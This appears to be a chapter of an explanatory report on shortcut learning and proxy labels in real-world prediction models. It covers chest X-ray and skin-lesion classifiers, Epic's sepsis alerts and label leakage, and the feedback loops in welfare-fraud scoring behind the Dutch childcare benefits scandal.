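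The researchers also trained a separate network to name the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. To see how, they made heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that contribute most to a network's output. The metal letter stood out, but it was not essential. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of the 49 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering up the letter would not have removed the shortcut.

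In the study by Zech and colleagues, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked at the images. A hospital that trains a model solely on its own patients can thus have the same problem on a smaller scale. A popular version of the study says the network detected pneumonia by recognising a portable scanner, which staff wheel to patients too ill to travel, but Zech and colleagues raised that only as something a network could learn.

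The Indiana results are less certain than the others because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels were also broader, since a case counted as positive even if a radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. That difference may explain some of the poor transfer between hospitals, but it cannot explain the results of the experiment with the altered rates, because the labelling methods were the same throughout.

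Developers can try to stop a model from using a cue once they know about it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier trained so that its output carried no information about whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The classifier did better at outside hospitals than a standard network.

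### COVID-19 images from separate sources

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers needed images of infected patients quickly, and many took them from one public collection and images of uninfected patients from another. Any feature that distinguished the collections therefore also distinguished infected from uninfected patients, so a model could use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of model that others were reporting. One training set combined 408 COVID-19 images, collected from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 NIH images of people without the disease. In a more carefully matched set, both groups came from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different periods and not entirely from the same hospitals.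 Published papers gave instructions for making models rather than the models themselves, so the team built and audited hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

On new images from their own sources, the models had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995. When the researchers tested each model on the other set, these fell to 0.76 and 0.70. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the models lost roughly half of their apparent skill. Using the matched Spanish set did not prevent the drop. Simpler models also did worse on the other set, as did models tested only on infected patients whose X-rays a radiologist had judged to show signs of COVID-19.

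To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps by a method called Expected Gradients. It gives each pixel *i* of an image *x* this importance:

importance of pixel *i* = average of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

Here *x*′ is a comparison image from someone without COVID-19 and *f* is the model's output. The derivative measures how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly, and the computer averages it over many comparison images and many blends between *x*′ and *x*. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the comparison images and the output is sensitive to that difference. Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted side markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on their figures, or the bottom corners of the image.

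A heat map shows where a model is sensitive, but a radiologist still has to guess what about that region matters. The researchers therefore altered the images. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The uninfected patient's score rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%, although nothing in the lungs had changed. The infected patient's score fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so the model must have been using other features of that image too. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size and found that the markers mattered far more than chance would explain. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, also raised the score.

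The team concluded that a model can pass external validation and still depend on shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at almost any hospital. If either is correlated with infection in both the training data and the outside data, the shortcut will still work in the external test. External validation therefore catches only cues that differ between places.

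Reviews of the wider literature reached similar conclusions, though not always because the models had relied on shortcuts. Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, identified 2,212 studies of COVID-19 models for chest X-rays or CT scans, published or posted between January and early October 2020. They reviewed the 61 that passed a quality check and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. Researchers continued to publish such studies. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology*, which presents the episode as a warning to cancer researchers, counts more than 1,000 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays.

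Whether a data set contains shortcuts can depend on who assembled it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can respond to only one kind of cue, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the data set must contain that cue. The networks detected shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. Because sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, including the lungs, an ordinary heat map could centre on the lungs even when a model relied on these cues.

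### Ink beside a mole

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. Photographs of melanomas may therefore contain ink more often than photographs of harmless moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether the ink affected a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe.

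To change the image without changing the disease, the researchers photographed 130 skin lesions, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking the surrounding skin with violet surgical ink. They then cropped the marked photographs to show only the lesion.

| Photograph | Melanomas found (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 harmless moles) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
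| With ink, cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink markings on the skin more than tripled the network's false alarms for melanoma. Each mole was photographed with and without the ink, so differences between patients cannot account for the change. Heat maps later linked the false alarms to the blue markings, but the paired photographs had already shown the effect. The researchers inferred that the network had learned to associate ink with melanoma from its training images, which is plausible.

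The AUROC barely reflected the problem because it ignores the threshold for a warning. Ink raised the scores of harmless moles and melanomas alike, so their ranking changed little even though many harmless moles crossed the threshold. The network also did better on cropped photographs than on those that had never had ink. Perhaps other features of the surrounding skin had been misleading it too, or perhaps it worked better on close-ups.

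### Chest drains in images of collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the model is needed for patients without one, whose collapsed lungs nobody has noticed.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined another copy of CheXNet, trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without drains. The team then recorded whether each patient with a collapsed lung in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The AUROC was 0.87 for the whole set, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77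 for those without. The positive predictive value was 0.90 for patients with drains and 0.60 for those without.

The researchers discovered that the model relied on chest drains because a person who knew what a drain was for read the errors one by one. Neither external validation nor a heat map led them to it. External validation would probably have missed the problem, since hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues had warned of this the year before, adding that in an emergency department such a model might wrongly clear patients because they had no drain.

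The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may not be due entirely to the model's reliance on drains. Doctors are less likely to put a drain in a small collapse, and small collapses are harder to see, so even a model that used only the lungs might do worse on patients without drains. Researchers would need the same X-ray with and without the drain to separate the two explanations. Whatever the cause, the published average did not show that the model did worse on the patients at greatest risk.

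Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate part of the search. A computer grouped the images of patients with collapsed lungs into clusters by the network's internal description of each. In the cluster with the most errors, 17% of images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. A clinician who compared the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. The same technique failed to isolate the groups that the network classified poorly in a set of bone X-rays, so it can't replace having a person examine the errors.

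### Shortcuts in medical foundation models

Since these studies, developers have moved from training a separate network for each disease to adapting foundation models. These are large networks trained once on many images, often without diagnoses, to turn any image into a list of numbers that describes it. A hospital or company can then build a small classifier that uses this description. Training on images from many hospitals should weaken the traces of any single hospital, but any trace that gets into the description is passed on to every tool built on it.

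PathoROB, a test of foundation models for microscope images of tissue, covered 20 models and 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, several of the models represented images from the same centre as more similar than images of the same kind of tissue. When the testers deliberately made the diagnosis correlate with the centre, as in Zech's experiment, models whose representations made technical traces of the centre easier to detect led to more errors.

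The review adds that a classifier does not necessarily use a trace that somebody can read from a description. The same caution applies to the older work. Zech's hospital-recognising network proved that the X-rays contained information about which hospital they came from, but only the experiment with altered pneumonia rates showed that a pneumonia model would use it. According to the review, removing every trace can also suppress medically real differences between groups of patients.

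*RoentMod* (2025) describes a generative model that edits real chest X-rays to add or change a finding, which lets researchers make altered images on a larger scale. Its experiments suggest that current classifiers that report many diseases at once may use one disease as a clue to another. For example, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs often occur together, so a classifier may raise its score for the first because it has detected the second. This shortcut is harder to spot than a metal letter because it relies on a real medical finding. Vision-language models, which write reports on images in ordinary words, could have the same weakness because they learn from reports in which the same findings occur together, but *RoentMod*'s experiments were only on classifiers.

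Chest drains remain a standard test case. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) treats them as a current danger to patients and adds another example, the cables of heart monitors, which classifiers can use to detect a partly collapsed lung. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tries to find the drain without specifying it in advance. The researchers split the internal description produced by RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model, into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best distinguished images with a collapsed lung from those without. They then used a language model to judge which of these were not themselves evidence of the disease. This automates what Oakden-Rayner's radiologist did by eye, and its success depends on whether the language model can identify what a drain is for,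 as the radiologist could.

Progress in explaining the failures has been slower. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of how written annotations influence chest X-ray models, treats the existence of shortcuts as established, but not their mechanism. It reports no known earlier work that located the part of a medical vision transformer that carries out a shortcut. Adding more images does not necessarily help either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which instead offers tools for inspecting images before training.

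### Whether a shortcut reached patients

Researchers caught most of these failures before any patient was involved. Zech's pneumonia screening was a simulation, DeGrave's team built its models to audit them, and Oakden-Rayner's team studied a public copy of a research network. The skin network comes closest to a case from practice, because clinics could have been using it when Winkler's team tested it. But the researchers applied the ink themselves, and the study reports no operations caused by false alarms. All four cases therefore stay at the first evidence grade.

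There appears to be no published case in which investigators traced a wrong decision about a patient to a shortcut in an approved or deployed imaging product. This offers limited reassurance, because such errors would be hard to trace. If a dermatologist removes a harmless mole after a false alarm, the laboratory reports that it was harmless and no one investigates further. If a model gives a low score to a collapsed lung and a doctor agrees, the hospital records a missed diagnosis. To identify a shortcut as the cause, someone would have to keep the image and the score, suspect the cue, and rerun the same version of the product with the cue removed.

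## Sepsis warnings that hospitals used before independent testing

Hundreds of American hospitals were already scoring patients with Epic's sepsis model when researchers outside the company first tested it on a large scale. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and its early signs resemble those of many milder illnesses, so a reliable early warning would be valuable. Because hospital computers had stored the scores, researchers could measure the model's errors in daily use.

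### From Epic's data to a pop-up on the ward

Epic sells the electronic record software that hospital staff use to order tests and read results. It built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2017 or 2018 (accounts differ). The model is a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic kept the formula secret, though it was simple enough for people to follow.

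Aquino (2019) described in the magazine CAP Today how Saint Louis University Hospital used its sepsis warning software. Every 15 minutes, the software scanned the records of patients in the emergency department and on the wards and calculated each patient's risk of sepsis, from 0 to 100%. It used age and other personal details, vital signs such as temperature and heart rate, existing illnesses, feeding tubes and drips, blood results, and various drugs.

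A score of 6% in the emergency department, or 8% on a ward, triggered a pop-up alert. If the patient's symptoms fitted sepsis, the clinician had to open a list of standard sepsis treatment orders. Otherwise the clinician could record that the symptoms did not fit, that the patient needed further assessment, or that appropriate treatment was already in place. Staff responded to about 50–60% of alerts within 30 minutes.

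The hospital had good reason to replace its previous alarm, which used a short checklist of signs of inflammation known as SIRS. "Pretty much everybody" who came in set it off, according to T. Scott Isbell, the hospital's director of clinical chemistry. Epic's model was also easy to adopt because it was built into software that hospitals already had. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) cited a statement by Epic's chief executive that the record system served 54% of patients in the United States.

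Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Karandeep Singh, who chaired a committee overseeing machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, found that no one had independently checked such figures, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. His hospital already had a licence to use the model.

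### The first large outside test

Singh's team published its results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The team examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted scores only up to the time a patient met a standard definition of sepsis. They left out stays in which the software could show staff an alert, because an alert might have changed the patient's treatment. The "alerts" in the study are therefore scores of 6 or more, the level at which Michigan's software would produce an alert.

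| | Score of 6 or more | Score always below 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's AUROC was 0.63. It flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so a clinician who examined each flagged patient once would see about eight patients for every one who developed sepsis. If clinicians re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, they would need 109 examinations to find one case of sepsis that developed within the next four hours.

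Trade journalists often misreported the AUROC as a detection rate. In *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, for example, TechTarget wrote that the model in the 2021 study "correctly flags sepsis risk only 63% of the time". That figure is how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. The model detected only 33% of sepsis cases. The University of Michigan made a similar mistake when it announced its later study, describing an AUROC of 0.87 as correctly identifying a high-risk patient "87% of the time".

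According to treatment records, doctors gave antibiotics before sepsis began, or within three hours afterwards, to roughly 1,690 of the 2,552 patients. A warning might have helped the remaining 860 or so the most, and the model flagged 183 of them, about one in five. Most of its other correct flags were for patients whom doctors were already treating in time.

Epic said doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. It also objected to Michigan's low threshold. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company recommends a higher one for doctors and nurses to reduce false alarms. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested to hospitals, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

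### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Singh offered a better explanation for the gap between Epic's figures and his own. Epic had trained the model on patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the start of sepsis from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics or blood tests. Billing codes are a proxy for whether a patient had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. The clinician's response is a proxy for when the patient became ill. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect modeled when clinicians notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but relied on a definition of little use to a hospital.

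The inputs caused a related problem because they included drugs, including antibiotics. Suppose a patient has a fever and a fast pulse at 14:00. In an invented version of the formula, her points add up to −3.5, which gives a risk of 1/(1 + e^3.5), or 2.9%. At 14:10 her doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. At 14:15 the software rescans her record and adds 1.0 for the antibiotics, which raises the risk to 7.6% and triggers an alert. At 15:00 a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, and she now meets the formal definition of sepsis.

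A researcher who counts every score before 15:00 would credit the model with 45 minutes' warning. The higher score is accurate, since patients on antibiotics are more likely than others to have sepsis, but it gives the doctor no new information because her own order produced it. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer. It resembles the timing mistake in sepsis-treatment research, where the record of a patient's state included measurements taken after the doctor's decision.

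In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen) as the moment when clinicians recognised possible sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

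| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the definition and before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The positive predictive value in the last row is no higher than the rate of sepsis across all stays (4.9%), so a flagged patient whom nobody had yet begun to treat was no more likely to develop sepsis than a patient picked at random.

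Leaked suspicion explains only part of the drop, because early predictions also have less data to draw on. The records of patients with sepsis held a median of 22 orders for tests and medicines at the first sign of treatment, and 79 when the patients met the definition of sepsis. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, personal details and past visits, with no information about what doctors had ordered. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so most of the drop in Epic's model might have happened even without leakage.

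The strictest test may also understate the model's performance a little. In 47% of sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment was a lactate test, which a hospital can order as a routine precaution before anyone seriously suspects sepsis, so some scores that the researchers excluded might still have been useful. But a blood culture usually reflects a strong suspicion of sepsis, and when the researchers counted all scores up to the first blood culture, the AUROC was still only 0.53.

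Hospitals could see from the list of inputs that the score depended on drugs, and a clinician might have guessed the problem from that. Researchers needed the time of every score and every order to measure the size of the problem, and publishing the model's weights would not have provided those times.

### Alert fatigue

When most alarms are false, staff may start to ignore all of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The opposite problem is automation bias, in which people trust a machine too readily, and both could occur on the same ward. Michigan stopped its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

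*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* considers two explanations for the nurses' complaints. COVID-19 changed the mix of patients, which can make a model less accurate. But even correct alerts are disruptive when there are too few staff to respond, and in the first wave more than a quarter of hospitalised patients needed a transfer to intensive care or died. The paper links the reports of over-alerting to the number of alerts, which a hospital can count without knowing whether each one was right.

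A simpler alarm does not solve the problem. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a 2023 comparison in which the SIRS checklist warned earlier than Epic's model and missed fewer cases. But nearly every patient in Saint Louis had set off the SIRS alarm. A tool that flags almost every patient will miss few cases, but its alerts do little to help staff decide whom to see first.

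### Results elsewhere and the second version

Michigan's patients are not typical of every hospital's, so its poor results might not have applied elsewhere. A study of nine hospitals, reported in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis and cancer were more common and where more patients had several illnesses. But the model also performed poorly in two county emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) measured a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes there.

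Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined the results of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the average AUROC for sepsis as 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Only some of the studies concerned sepsis, and they differed widely in their patients and methods, so the average doesn't reliably show how well the tool works at any one hospital. Epic replied that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models, and pointed to a new validation of its current sepsis model.

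Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that validation in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The second version, which Epic released in 2022, adds up the results of many small decision trees instead of using one list of weights, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Epic also changed the label from billing codes to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs.

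The researchers ran both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set so that each version detected 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13–26% for the new version and 7–14% for the old. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. On this evidence, Epic corrected much of the fault that Kamran and colleagues had found.

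The improved version uses a formula that is harder to follow than the original. Epic also changed the label and added local adjustment, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra complexity contributed. The first version was the simpler of the two, which counts against the idea that it failed because it was too complex.

The new results also need some caution. The threshold that found 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. The new version also cannot reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour with no blood count. These patients made up 10–30% of all sepsis cases.

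The label also still depends on clinicians' suspicion. Under the researchers' adaptation of Sepsis-3, a patient counted as a case only if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model flagged a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated, the alert would be counted as a false alarm. Conversely, an alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which could turn a doubtful case into an official one and make the model look better. The researchers thought this unlikely to have had much effect, because recorded sepsis rates did not change when hospitals switched versions of the model.

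The new version still produced many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make each alert more accurate.

Epic's reply to the 22-study analysis therefore described its newest product fairly, but many patients were still receiving scores from the old one. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

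### A 99% figure that says little about children

Epic also offers a model for children, which Nationwide Children's Hospital developed. A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* tested it on 166,943 visits to eight emergency departments in New York. Sepsis was involved in 189 of the visits, about 0.1%. TechTarget reports that the model identified 36% of these within 24 hours of arrival. Its positive predictive value was 3%.

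The negative predictive value, the share of children without an alert who really did not have sepsis, was 99%. TechTarget takes this to mean that clinicians can be nearly certain a child does not have sepsis if there is no alert. They could be nearly certain without the model. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 68 | 121 | 189 |
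| No sepsis | 2,200 | 164,554 | 166,754 |

Among the 164,675 children without an alert, 164,554, or 99.93%, did not have sepsis. Hospitals would have been right 99.89% of the time if they had ignored the model and assumed that no child had sepsis. About 1 in 1,360 children without an alert had sepsis, compared with about 1 in 880 of all children. That difference gives a parent or doctor little reason to rule out sepsis, and nearly two-thirds of the children with sepsis had no alert.

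A child flagged by the model had about a 3% chance of sepsis, roughly 27 times the average, which could justify a quick check by a nurse. By this measure, the children's model did better than the first adult version, whose flags before treatment made no difference to the odds of sepsis.

The model found only 22% of cases among Black children, and it did worse for children under five and in smaller community hospitals. These differences are worth investigating, but there were 189 cases in total, so the figure for any one group is based on few children.

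Epic objected that the study had used the Phoenix criteria, which define childhood sepsis differently from the model. That could account for some of the missed cases. The company also cited a 2025 study from Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, where children with sepsis received intravenous fluids significantly faster after the hospital introduced the model. The study appears to be *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*, which covers two emergency departments where an alert to the nurse led staff to hold a "sepsis huddle". The huddle may explain some of the faster treatment.

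### Whether alerts changed treatment

The first adult model and the children's model both reach the second evidence grade, because researchers measured errors in products that hospitals were using. Neither reaches the third. A doctor could prescribe unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alarm, and a busy nurse could take the lack of an alert to mean that a patient was safe, but proving either would require evidence that the score changed what the clinician did. The 2021 study could not provide that evidence, because the researchers deliberately excluded stays in which staff might have seen an alert.

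About 60% of the patients whom the model missed in 2021 received timely antibiotics anyway. A warning might have helped the other 40%, but its absence did harm only if staff were relying on the model's alerts. Otherwise, the hospital would have been just as slow without the software.

Studies of hospitals that turned on the alerts have mixed results. Kamran and colleagues cite one that found patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any faster. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic told Wired in 2021 that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and that the company pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An inaccurate alert can improve care if it makes staff look at patients more often. Staff training or new treatment rules introduced at the same time can also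 improve care.

TREWS, a different sepsis warning system, has stronger evidence of benefit. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied it at five hospitals, where clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38%. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022), mortality among more than 6,800 patients with sepsis was 19% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The comparison was not randomised, and clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the patient's illness is easier to recognise or the ward is less busy, either of which could improve survival. The study shows that clinicians will respond to most alerts if they find them worth reading, but its results are not evidence that Epic's model works.

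More recent studies have tested warnings of general deterioration, such as Epic's Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care. The index had an average AUROC of 0.79 in the Northwell analysis. Edelson (2024) compared several early-warning scores and found that the index had a positive predictive value of only 6.3% at a moderate threshold, the lowest of the group, though it typically gave at least 20 hours' warning.

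Even so, alerts of this kind may save lives. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team. The calls were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more visits by the team. This does not prove that the calls prevented deaths, and extra visits by experienced staff might help patients even if the model was poor at identifying who needed them. Unlike a sepsis pop-up, though, the system notified the team without a busy clinician first having to decide whether to act on an alert.

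## Fraud and crime predictions trained on past investigations

Hospitals usually count a patient as a sepsis case only if a doctor suspected an infection, which complicated the tests of Epic's model. Welfare agencies and police forces have even less complete records of what they want to predict. A welfare office knows that a claim is false only if somebody checked it, and a police force knows about a burglary only if a victim reported it or an officer found it. A model trained on such records learns partly where officials looked, and its users can easily mistake that for where fraud and crime occur.

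### How unequal checks become a prediction

Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 claimants in the north of a city and 10,000 in the south, and one claim in ten in each half contains a serious error. The inspectors have always distrusted the south, so in the first year they check a random 2,000 claims there and a random 500 in the north.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims each year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
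| Claims with a serious error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims checked, first year | 500 | 2,000 |
| Errors found, first year | 50 | 200 |
| Claims checked, second year | 0 | 2,500 |
| Errors found, second year | 0 | 250 |

If the developer treats every unchecked claim as correct, the training data show errors in 0.5% of northern claims and 2% of southern ones. The model therefore gives southern claims a risk score four times as high. In the second year, the agency checks the 2,500 claims with the highest scores, all of them in the south. The inspectors find 250 errors there and record none in the north because they checked no northern claims. The records now contain nine times as many errors from the south as from the north, and a model retrained on them will widen the gap in risk scores.

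The inspectors found 250 errors in each year, so the score did not help them. But an agency that saw only its southern results would not know this. To find out, it would have to keep checking some claims at random in both halves, including claims with low scores.

The developer could instead train the model only on claims that inspectors checked. That works in this example because inspectors found errors in 10% of checked claims in both halves. It fails if inspectors chose claims differently in each half. Suppose they checked claims at random in the north but followed up neighbours' tips in the south, and 30% of the tips were right. The training data would then show error rates of 10% in the north and 30% in the south, although the true rates are equal.

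Arrest is a proxy label for crime with the same weakness, since an arrest requires both an offence and an officer who acts on it. If people in two neighbourhoods use drugs equally often, police will make more arrests in the one with more patrols. A model trained on those arrests will then recommend more patrols there, which will lead to still more arrests.

### What the Dutch childcare model learned

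The Dutch government helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. Its tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of claiming this money fraudulently, in a scandal that became public in 2018. Officials used a predictive model, among other methods, to choose which claims to examine.

Two official documents describe it in detail. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported on the use of applicants' nationality in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) is a letter to parliament from the state secretary responsible for benefits.

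The benefits office used the model from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, before the office paid out, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1 for the risk of an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff then checked by hand as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, this meant the top 100 childcare applications.

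Employees trained the model on applications that staff had already checked and found correct or incorrect. They later added applications the model had selected, which creates the kind of loop in the example above. They also added randomly chosen applications, which should have weakened the loop, but the ministry does not give the proportions of each. The label "incorrect" covered both fraud and honest mistakes, such as a parent misreading the form.

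Training produced a scorecard, a list of indicators with points for each answer. The indicators included income, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the distance between home and the childcare provider, and existing benefit debts. If the model treated debt as a sign of risk, a family that had to repay money after one check could have become more likely to face another.

Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Ministerie van Financiën says it was included because a criminal group had recently used Bulgarians' names to claim benefits, and because staff had found that people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes in their applications. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, but not enough to produce a high score alone. Contrary to some accounts of the scandal, the model did not use second nationalities, so someone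 with Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch.

The indicator lost its predictive value over the years, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. The ministry suggests that clearer guidance, some of it in other languages, may have helped foreign applicants avoid mistakes. If so, the model had been measuring how hard the form was for them. Their difficulty was a reason to offer help, but the office used the score to decide whose payments to withhold pending a review.

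The staff who checked the applications saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. This may have stopped them from simply agreeing with a high score, but they also could not judge whether the reason was a good one. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authorities consistently refused to explain their decisions, and that parents could not find out how the model worked or even get meaningful confirmation that it existed.

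Yet the model was simple enough to understand, since a scorecard can fit on a few sheets of paper. As early as 2013, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. After hearing the benefits office's explanation, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The office kept the indicator for another five years, so, as with Robodebt, the scheme continued after people had seen its weakness.

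### How much of the scandal came from the model

A check could hurt a family even if it found nothing wrong. New applicants waited a month or more for their money, and the Dutch Ministry of Finance accepts that this could put them in financial difficulty. Existing claimants kept their old payments but had to wait for any increase. If a parent did not send the documents staff requested, or the office lost them, staff could wrongly cut the benefit.

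The largest losses came from the law and how strictly officials applied it. A parent could lose the right to the benefit over a small error, and the office then demanded back money it had already paid, sometimes thousands of euros. The ministry concedes that checks intended to prevent large repayments often caused them. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent families with trivial mistakes into this system.

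Officials also searched for organised fraud manually. From 2013, they counted applicants by nationality to look for unusual increases. In one investigation they requested the records of every Ghanaian applicant, and in another those of every Bulgarian applicant. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found these searches discriminatory and called the two single-nationality requests extremely improper. It could not rule out that some of the counts had also included second nationalities.

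That may explain why people often think the model used second nationalities. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax service, and DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reported that inspectors should not have used second nationalities to decide whom to investigate. The authority's own report makes clear that the model never used them.

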